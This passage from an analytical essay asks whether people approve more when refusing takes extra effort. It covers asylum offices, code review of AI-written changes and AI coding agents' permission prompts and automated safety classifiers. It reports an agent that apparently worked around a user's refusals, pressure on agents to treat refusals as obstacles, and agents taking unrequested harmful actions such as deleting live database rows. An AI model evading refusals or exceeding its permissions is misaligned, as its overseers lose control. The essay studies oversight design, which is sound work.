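| New York and Boston asylum offices | Referring the case to court | Very few grants, but no comparison of the same officers with more and less time | Suspicion of fraud, supervisors' views, applicants who want a referral |
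| British asylum units | Probably granting | The grant rate fell while output rose | Stricter proof, changes in claimants' countries, inexperienced staff |
| Two federal appeals courts | Probably affirming | Fewer reversals in unrelated civil cases | Errors that busy judges failed to notice |
| Cigna | Denying the claim | Unknown | The company's savings, trust in software |

In the American asylum offices and the appeals courts, refusing is quicker, and it is also what a reviewer should do when the evidence doesn't settle the case. Asylum seekers have to prove their claims, and people who appeal have to show that the trial judge made a mistake. A reviewer who stops examining a case early may therefore refuse even if a refusal takes as long to write up as an approval.

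A former asylum officer told Gorrivan and colleagues that rushed interviews probably lead to more negative decisions because applicants don't have time to tell a story that shows they are eligible. Interpreters slow the conversation, which leaves even less time. The Boston office granted asylum to 27.5 percent of English speakers and 14.6 percent of other applicants. This gap fits the officer's explanation but could also reflect bias or differences in nationality and education.

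Disability hearings could in principle show whether reviewers are shortening their review or avoiding extra writing. Claimants have to prove their disability, so a shortened review should lead to more denials. A denial usually takes longer to write than an award, so avoiding the extra writing should lead to more awards. An asylum office could test this more directly by requiring officers, in randomly chosen cases, to analyze every element of the claim before referring it, just as they would for a grant. If officers have been referring cases to save work, they should grant more of the claims in that group, even with interviews of the same length.

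## Is approval the easy way out in code review?

Approval takes the least work of the formal answers a code reviewer can give, but a reviewer can also simply not respond. AI tools have recently multiplied the number of changes waiting for review, and busy reviewers now comment on a smaller share of them and leave more of them to software. It is less clear whether reviewers also accept more bad changes, because the researchers who counted approvals and comments didn't know which changes deserved rejection.

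### The work behind each answer

On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Reviewers can approve it, comment without taking a side, or ask for changes. Someone with authority over the project can merge it (add it to the shared code) or close it without merging. Nobody has to respond, although a project may require approval before a merge.

| Response | Work now | Work later |
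|---|---|---|
| Approve | Reading, however closely; no text needed | Usually none |
| Comment | Reading and writing | Perhaps a discussion |
| Request changes | Finding a fault and describing it | Reading each new version |
| Close unmerged | A click; a reason is optional | Perhaps a complaint or a new attempt |
| Leave it alone | None | Perhaps a reminder |

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) explains that every revision repeats the review until the two sides reach a conclusion, so requesting changes takes the most work. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a change, 10 to describe a fault, and 10 to check each revision. A change that needs two revisions takes her 50 minutes, while approving it at the start would have taken 20, or less if she skimmed.

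Closing a pull request can be as quick as approving it. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 unmerged pull requests, 109 from each of five AI coding agents and 109 from people. In 68 percent of them, nobody had explained why the pull request wasn't merged. Some contributors had closed their own pull requests, so not all of these were refusals by a reviewer. But a maintainer (someone who looks after a public project) can evidently turn away a stranger's code without giving a reason, though refusing a colleague that way is presumably harder.

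Approving code that still needs work can also be policy. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes a rule at Google that let an author send a change to several reviewers and commit it as soon as one approved, provided that the author or that reviewer was an owner of the code. The author then dealt with the other reviewers' comments in a separate change. Under such a rule, approving a change with a known flaw isn't necessarily wrong, because the team has decided to fix small problems afterwards. Criticism also takes less work, since a reviewer can point out a flaw without holding up the change.

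### Overload can show up as delay

Unlike a patent examiner, who eventually has to decide every application, a code reviewer can often leave a review undecided, so a shortage of time may lengthen the queue instead of raising approvals. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) cites earlier research in which reviews took longer when reviewers had more of them waiting. At Microsoft, a tool that factored each reviewer's open reviews into its recommendations cut review times by 14 to 21 percent, depending on the project.

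The load is also very uneven. In the projects that *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) examined, the busiest fifth of reviewers did 80 percent of the reviews. A project's average load can therefore look manageable while its busiest reviewers have far too much to review.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience, and 78 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. When an AI-written pull request lacked a clear purpose, evidence of testing or someone accountable for it, respondents were more likely to postpone it, pass it on, check it more strictly or reject it. The researchers do not list approving it to get rid of it among the responses, although reviewers might be reluctant to admit to that.

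Rahman and colleagues cite research by Li and others that found pull requests stalled or were abandoned when maintainers didn't respond. They also cite a study of 294 repositories (stores of a project's code) by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. If maintainers are short of time, they seem to be saving it by leaving more pull requests from people they don't know unmerged, which is the opposite of a drift toward approval. But one-time contributors may also have started sending worse code, which AI tools make easy to produce.

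### A company that doubled its output

A company is a better place to look for the drift toward approval because employees can't ignore each other's work so easily. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data on 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

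The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
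| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests were still approved silently, but each reviewer now handled twice as many pull requests, so the median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before. The median number of reviews with written comments stayed at about three a month per reviewer. This resembles the ceiling on rejections described earlier, where reviewers have time for only a few laborious reviews and deal with the rest quickly.

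The share of pull requests that no person reviewed grew from 11 percent to 32 percent, about as much as commented reviews fell. So overall, the company mostly replaced commented reviews with software, not with silent approvals. Late in the period, it also began letting some changes through after an AI review and an automatic approval.

A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or the AI tool may have caught the problems first. Load alone cannot explain the change either, because over the same period AI-written code went from almost none of the company's pull requests to about 90 percent, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues estimated how much AI raised output by comparing each developer before and after they started using it, but for the review trends they had only one company's record over time,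 with no comparison group.

The researchers compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to a conclusion. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved AI-written code with less scrutiny than other code. But the same busy people reviewed both kinds, so the comparison can't show whether being busy made them more lenient toward both.

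Delays grew too. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human review with comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

### What steady merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the company's merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. A drift toward approval should have raised the rate if code quality had stayed the same, but quality may have changed. Suppose 9 in 100 changes used to be bad and reviewers caught them all, so they merged 91. If 30 in 100 are now bad and reviewers catch half, the merge rate falls to 85 percent even though reviewers now let through 15 bad changes instead of none.

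Developers abandon some of their own changes, so not every unmerged change was rejected. AI makes a first attempt easier, so they may now abandon more changes before a reviewer gets to them.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are a better indicator of quality because they happen after the merge. They fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40 percent, but the number of all pull requests rose by 80 percent. This is fair evidence that there was no wave of changes so broken that colleagues had to remove them.

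Evidence from reverts is weaker for ordinary bugs, because someone has to notice a bug before reverting the change that caused it, and may prefer to fix it instead. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times its earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole. Without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these pull requests fixed old bugs or new ones.

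He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the 14 days after one of their AI-written changes was merged. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. This check misses fixes by other developers and faults that took longer to appear. The researchers conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

### Fewer comments per line in public projects

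Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar thinning of review in the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. They compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. People kept reviewing about 80 percent of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier rate for those pull requests and to 36 percent for pull requests with traces of AI.

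The authors, who want auditors to test whether developers at AI companies understand the code they are responsible for, read the fall in comments per line as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Much of the fall could come from the growth in code. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code, so if reviewers had written as many comments per contributor as before, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35 percent of its old level. Reviewers may be commenting as much as ever, as at the company, while the amount of code grows. The study covers only merged pull requests, so it can't show whether reviewers were accepting a larger share.

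People were much less likely to review pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of them a quarter. They reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these pull requests by the end, down from about half in early 2024.

### Pull requests that nobody reviews

Headline figures on unreviewed AI code can mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub repositories received no review of any kind. But in repositories that also had pull requests from people, 29 percent of agents' pull requests and 35 percent of people's went unreviewed. Many of the agents' unreviewed pull requests must therefore come from projects that review little.

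By their counts, people reviewed about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests in the shared repositories and 31 percent of those written by people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on people's work.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that among pull requests that people and AI produced together, 79 percent of those merged and 60 percent of those closed without merging had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. When a contributor merges their own code without anyone else seeing it, no reviewer has made a decision, so the gap may not mean that reviewers approve with less scrutiny than they reject. Making rejection less work would not fix the missing review in those cases.

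In the data that Nakashima and colleagues used, projects merged 82.6 percent of people's pull requests and about 77 percent of agents'. OpenAI's Codex had a higher rate than people, at 85.8 percent, but the rate was 74.6 percent for Cursor, 71.3 percent for Claude Code, and about 55 percent each for Devin and GitHub Copilot. The agent-written pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025.

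These differences don't measure how strict reviewers were. Some authors opened pull requests only to try out an agent and never meant to merge them. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32 percent of its unmerged ones in the sample.

Merge speed is no better a guide to whether reviewers approve because it takes less work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. The agents' pull requests may have merged faster because they covered small, well-defined tasks.

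### Linking bugs to busy reviewers

The claim that overloaded code reviewers approve too much is so far only a plausible explanation for their thinner reviews. Testing it requires knowing which approved changes were bad. A company could trace each later bug to the change that introduced it, then look up how many reviews the approver had waiting at the time. If the same reviewer let through more bugs on busy days than on quiet ones, in changes of similar size and difficulty, load would be a likely cause. Assigning reviewers at random would make the comparison stronger, because difficult changes might otherwise go to the busiest experts.

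This would still not separate reluctance to request changes from reading too quickly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which reports what practitioners say about reviewing AI-written code, calls for controlled experiments on approval decisions. One such experiment could plant known faults in code, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures, and vary how much work it takes to object. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a suitable tool. When a reviewer identifies a flaw, the tool writes the corrected code and attaches it to the reviewer's comment. Giving it to a random half of reviewers would serve the same purpose as the prepared list of reasons suggested earlier, provided both halves spent equally long reading the code.

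## How do the permission prompts of AI agents recreate the asymmetry?

A code reviewer can leave a change waiting for days, but an AI agent that asks for permission usually stops until its user answers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found permission prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. If the user approves, the agent carries on, but if she refuses, she often has to tell it what to do instead or wait while it tries something else. Refusing therefore tends to take more work than approving, although she doesn't have to justify a refusal and it delays her own work.

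### One prompt in Claude Code

In Manual mode, Claude Code's prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The answer options are three kinds of yes, followed by no.

A plain yes runs the command once. The second answer also saves an allow rule, which lets similar commands run without a prompt in every later session in the same project. The third runs the command and switches the session to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user.

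According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user rejects a request without commenting, the agent normally stops until it gets a new instruction. If she adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. She can also comment on an approval, but the agent keeps working with or without one.

None of the four answers means "no, and don't ask again." To refuse a type of command permanently, the user has to write a deny rule in the settings. Anthropic could have made this easier, as it did for the prompt that appears when an agent in auto mode first tries to read a file outside the project's folders. That prompt offers two kinds of yes and two kinds of no, and one of the nos blocks all such reads from then on. The agent keeps working whichever answer the user picks.

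### The same choice in other products

Other coding tools offer similar answers.

| Product | Yes, once | A broader yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run this command | Save a rule for similar commands, or switch to auto mode | Stop, or continue with the user's comment |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Run this command | Allow the same tool for the rest of the session | Cancel, and tell the agent what to do differently |
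| Visual Studio Code | Run this command | Allow similar commands or all commands, for the session or the project | Skip, and send a message |
| OpenAI Codex | Accept | Accept, and save a rule for similar commands | Decline |

GitHub's option for refusing is worded "No, and tell Copilot what to do differently," so refusing includes the extra work of telling the agent what to do instead. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to its code editor, likewise tells users to skip a doubtful command and then send a message correcting the agent. The Codex answers come from *Codex CLI Smart Approvals*, a post on a developer's blog (Vaughan, 2026).

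Codex is designed to ask for permission less often. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent normally works in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The agent edits files and runs commands within those limits without asking, and prompts the user before going beyond them.

Refusing also takes a little more effort if the tool preselects yes. OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a set of third-party notes on agents' source code, reports that in one tool, pressing Enter without typing anything usually approves the request. The same tool can also offer an option to make a refusal last for the rest of the session, which Claude Code's ordinary command prompt lacks.

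### Working out what the command does

Rejecting a command takes extra work because the user of an agent must first understand it well enough to see a problem, just as a patent examiner must first find a ground for rejection.

Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking the user, so she never reviews these easy cases. It does ask when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Some of the prompts she sees are therefore about commands that are also hard for a person to read.

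Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Only 48 percent of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. Many look for signs of danger, with 77 percent checking more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent when a request is unexpected.

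These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they may overstate how much people read. People can also read a prompt and still misunderstand it. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.

A single prompt takes little time, but Wang and colleagues point out that one coding task can trigger dozens. If there are 40, understanding them at 20 seconds each takes about 13 minutes, whereas approving them unread at 2 seconds each takes 80 seconds. One of the interviewees said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

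### Telling the agent what to do instead

When the user explains a refusal, she is telling the agent how to continue her task, rather than justifying her decision to a court or an appeals board.

The agent's user has a harder job than the patent examiner in one way. An examiner has to say what is wrong with an invention but doesn't have to invent a better one. A user who refuses a command may have to suggest another way to get the same result, and she may be using an agent because she doesn't know one. She can still refuse and let the agent look for an alternative, but then she has to judge that too.

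### When the agent tries another route

A refused applicant may appeal or refile. A refused agent may look for another way to finish the task.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging in a mode in which it was supposed to ask for permission. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues caution that an agent that continues after a refusal may have found a permitted alternative rather than bypassed the refusal. The interviewee couldn't tell which had happened.

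Often a user who denies a request will want the agent to find an alternative. In OpenAI's Auto-review feature, a second agent decides on requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first agent, Codex, found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the second agent's denials. But OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat a refusal as one more obstacle.

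Refusing takes longer when the agent keeps trying. Suppose each refusal takes the user a minute, and after half of her refusals the agent makes another request that she also has to refuse. She will refuse twice on average, which takes two minutes. If the agent makes another request after three quarters of her refusals, she will refuse four times on average.

Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, an agent told not to read a password file may still look for the password elsewhere, so the user could instead forbid anything that needs the password. A broader refusal would take more thought the first time but could save the user from refusing each variation.

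### Where the comparison with an office breaks down

The user who reviews an agent's commands is also the person who wants the work done, so she delays her own work when she refuses one. An asylum officer's referral, by contrast, keeps only the applicant waiting.

She may also suffer the harm if she approves a bad command, for example by losing her files. In the threshold formula, this larger personal loss should make her less sensitive to the effort of refusing than an official whose mistakes harm strangers, but only if she recognizes the danger. When she works on an employer's systems, much of the harm may fall on the company and its customers. Even so, 31 percent of the respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

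Users feel pressure to approve an agent's requests because they are short of time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and not reading anything, and another often approves without much thought in a rush to finish. Prendergast's explanation, that officials give in because they fear a complaint, doesn't apply here. An agent can make another request after a refusal, but it can't appeal to a higher authority that might penalize the user.

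The people a bad approval would harm, such as a company's customers, also can't object before the command runs, because they don't see the prompt.

The burden of proof also differs. Unlike a patent examiner, a user can refuse a command just because she doesn't understand it, and if she doesn't answer, the command doesn't run. This formally resembles the rule in the asylum offices, but refusing may be the quickest way for an asylum officer to finish, while it leaves the agent's user with an unfinished task.

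### From one approval to no prompts at all

Users and product designers can avoid prompts by letting more actions run unless someone stops them, a design called approve-by-default. It comes in several degrees.

| Design | What runs without a prompt | What refusing an action requires |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for most actions | Reading files and similar low-risk steps | Answering no, and often redirecting the agent |
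| "Don't ask again" | Later commands that match the saved rule | Remembering the rule and removing it |
| Broad allow rule | A whole family of commands | Narrowing the rule or adding a deny rule |
| Edits allowed in advance | Changes to files in the project | Reading the changes afterwards and undoing them |
| Approval of a whole plan | Edits, or whatever an automated check passes | Objecting before the work starts, or interrupting it |
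| Automated check | Whatever the check passes | Setting a limit in advance, or interrupting |
| No prompts | Nearly everything | Setting a limit in advance, interrupting, or repairing the damage |

The scope of a "don't ask again" approval varies. GitHub warns that if a user approves a command to delete one file and extends the approval to the rest of the session, Copilot can delete other files without asking. Claude Code offers a standing approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. When a user permanently approves a web address in Copilot, the approval applies to all of her sessions, not just those in the project she was working on.

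Wang and colleagues object that such approvals widen what an agent may do and that no system has a principled way to narrow it again. Users can delete saved rules, but they have to think to do it, while the chance to add one comes up in ordinary work. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user wants in future.

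Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It says 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. OpenAI found a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowing every command that starts with "python."

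A broad rule can be reasonable for users who run their agents in an isolated environment, where little can go wrong. In the survey, 82 percent of respondents said they were more willing to grant permissions in such an environment. But once the rule exists, the user no longer sees a prompt for any command it covers, including those they would have refused.

Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit project files without prompts, for people who prefer to review the changes afterwards. To reject a change, the reviewer then has to find it and reverse it. This can take less work than answering dozens of prompts if the project keeps earlier versions of its files, but it doesn't help with actions that nobody can reverse.

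In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what it will do. The user can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or ask for changes. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge than a terse command, and refusing it at the start interrupts less work. But users may also reject a plan because it needs improvement, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at catching dangerous actions in plans.

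A tool could go further and start on a plan unless the user objected in time. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can still approve it by accident, because the key combination that otherwise leaves plan mode approves the plan if pressed while the approval prompt is on the screen.

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI all have a mode that turns permission prompts off. Anthropic says 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in Claude Code's version of this mode, in which deny rules still apply and a few especially dangerous actions still need approval. Unless a deny rule blocks a bad action, the user has to notice and interrupt it, possibly within seconds. In the survey, 40 percent of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

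Claude Code also has a mode, intended for restricted environments and automated jobs, that automatically denies any action that would otherwise cause a prompt. In this mode, approving takes more work than rejecting because the user has to write the allow rules beforehand.

### An automated check as the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code then asked permission by default for every file change and shell command. On August 14, 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another default. By late November, it was the built-in default for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. In October, the company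 also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 and says Codex sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In May it was still optional, and requests went to the user by default. Copilot CLI has a similar option called assisted permissions.

Most of the time, an automated check takes over the work of refusing, so the user no longer has to understand the command, write an explanation or restart the task. In Claude Code, a classifier blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

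If the user wants a blocked action to go ahead, approving it now takes more work. In Claude Code, she can tell the agent to proceed, but she has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. To let it overwrite a shared branch of the code, for example, she has to say which branch. Her approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever she says. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, she picks the denied action from a list. This allows one retry, which the automated reviewer checks again and may still deny.

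Refusing an action that the classifier would allow is harder, because no prompt appears. The user can set a limit in advance, for example by telling Claude Code not to publish changes until she has reviewed them. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

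In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier doesn't have enough information about the user's systems, so many of these actions may be harmless. Still, the classifier has just blocked several actions, so the user has more reason to read the prompt than she would in Manual mode. She also has more reason to approve the action, because doing so turns auto mode back on.

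## How many bad requests do people approve, and is effort the reason?

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Anthropic put the share at 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. Neither figure shows how many of the approved requests were bad. In the most direct test of that, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 people one dangerous command, and 86 percent approved it. The effort of refusing may explain some of those approvals, but the experiment couldn't separate it from inattention, habit or having nothing to lose.

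### Approvals, allow rules and skipped prompts

Between Anthropic's two reports, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer objectionable commands. Allow rules should have raised the share, because they remove prompts that a user would always have approved and leave the more doubtful ones. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted prompts in either report, so the two figures may not be comparable.

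The 97 percent approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, about half of command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62 percent of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If these users would have approved everything anyway, the approval rate would be even higher with everyone answering every prompt.

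In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34 percent of respondents said they paid less attention to permission requests than they used to.

### If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that users approve 97 percent of all prompts, refusing 30 in every 1,000. If they catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, then about 1 in 220 refusals blocks a dangerous command and the rest block harmless ones.

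If they caught every dangerous command and refused just as many harmless ones as before, the approval rate that Anthropic reports would fall only from 97.0 to 96.9 percent.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that dangerous prompts are rare. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of dangerous prompts and approve every safe one, as many as 22 in 100 prompts could be dangerous and the approval rate would still be 97 percent.

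Bad requests are probably rare, though nobody has published a rate. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected only 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to record it, but it doesn't say how many sessions it searched.

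Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

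When danger is rare, careful reading also takes a lot of time for each disaster it prevents. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each prompt properly takes 18 seconds longer than approving it unread, reading all 1,000 takes an extra five hours. Even if reading always exposed the danger, it would save the user time only if the dangerous command would have taken her more than five hours to recover from. That is true of losing a month of unsaved work, but not of overwriting a file she can restore in a minute. A user who skips the reading isn't necessarily lazy, but she is taking a risk. If she answers 100 prompts a day and catches dangerous ones at the experimental rate, she will approve a dangerous one about every 12 working days.

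### The dangerous command that most testers approved

Anthropic recruited its 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

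Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. In a sample this large, chance would typically move that percentage by no more than about 2 points either way. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, so a reviewer that examined the commands could recognize most of them as dangerous.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If the rate was close to the 3 percent of prompts that ordinary users refuse, then late in a session testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

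Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made its automated check the default, and a low catch rate for people supports that decision. The announcement doesn't include the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It calls the participants "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, which leaves it unclear how much experience they had with such commands.

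The testers had little to lose. In the threshold formula, when a wrongful acceptance does the reviewer no harm, even a little extra work to reject makes approval the better choice for her. A tester who recognized the danger could therefore still have clicked yes, knowing the files weren't hers. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may read more carefully than they would at home. The catch rate among real users could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

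Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a careful minority would catch nearly all such commands or whether everyone catches one now and then. An employer could choose careful people to supervise its agents, but that wouldn't help much if everyone catches only the occasional bad command.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog the day after the announcement that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't lead to safe behavior. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, mainly the claim that its automated check resists attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment with human reviewers.

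Users also approve harmful actions outside test environments. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, so this isn't a rate for ordinary ones, and it doesn't measure how many harmful actions users refused.

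### A smaller study outside software

The closest independent comparison found a much higher catch rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

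| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| People answering | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Bad requests | One clearly dangerous command each | 7 of 18 actions, all beyond the assigned tasks |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | About 60% |
| Good requests refused | Not reported | About 6% |

Yan's participants approved about 73 percent of all actions, a much smaller share than Claude Code's users did, but 39 percent of the requests they reviewed were bad. They refused bad requests ten times as often as good ones, so they were telling the two apart.

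Some of the acceptances Yan counted as wrongful may have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't called for this, but many travelers would welcome it. Excluding the airport call, participants refused 68 percent of the assistant's overreaching actions. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

In this study, denying a request took no more work than allowing it, since participants only chose between the two and the scripted day continued either way. They still approved 40 percent of the requests that overreached. A difference in effort between the two choices can't explain those approvals, although some participants may have approved requests because reading them carefully was too much trouble.

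Having fewer prompts to answer didn't make people stricter either. In another group, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions, leaving participants with ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. They approved 46 percent of the overreach. But even in the longer version, people spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions, on average, which is too little time to learn much about fatigue over a working day. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk, so the study shares that weakness with Anthropic's.

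### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan usually takes more typing because the user has to say what should change. If only effort mattered, users would reject plans less often than permission requests.

The threshold formula can explain the difference by the size of the losses. Suppose a user measures every loss in minutes of her own time. Approving a bad plan would waste 60 minutes, rejecting a good one would waste 5, and writing her objections takes 3 minutes longer than approving. She should then reject a plan once the chance that it is bad exceeds 8/65, or about 12 percent. Approving a bad but harmless command would waste 2 minutes, refusing a good one would waste 1, and refusing takes half a minute longer than approving. Her threshold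 for the command is 1.5/3, or 50 percent. She therefore rejects plans on much weaker evidence, even though rejecting a plan takes six times as much extra work.

Plans are also easier to judge than many commands. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt for this one-line change showed a chain of instructions that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. A short command can be even harder to judge. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever that file contains, and the prompt doesn't show its contents.

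Finally, more plans than commands probably deserve rejection, because users may send back a plan just to improve it.

The comparison shows that a little extra typing doesn't stop people from rejecting something they have understood and care about. It doesn't show that effort has no effect, because all three differences favor rejecting plans, and users might reject even more plans if they could do it without typing.

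By the same arithmetic, if a bad command would destroy a day's work (480 minutes), the user in the example should refuse it when she sees even a 1 in 320 chance that it is bad. Without the extra half minute, her threshold would be 1 in 481. Both thresholds are so low that the work of refusing can't plausibly explain why someone with her own files at risk would approve a command she knows to be dangerous. It's more plausible that she approves it without finding out what it does, because finding out takes most of the work.

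### Tiredness, habit or a lesson from experience

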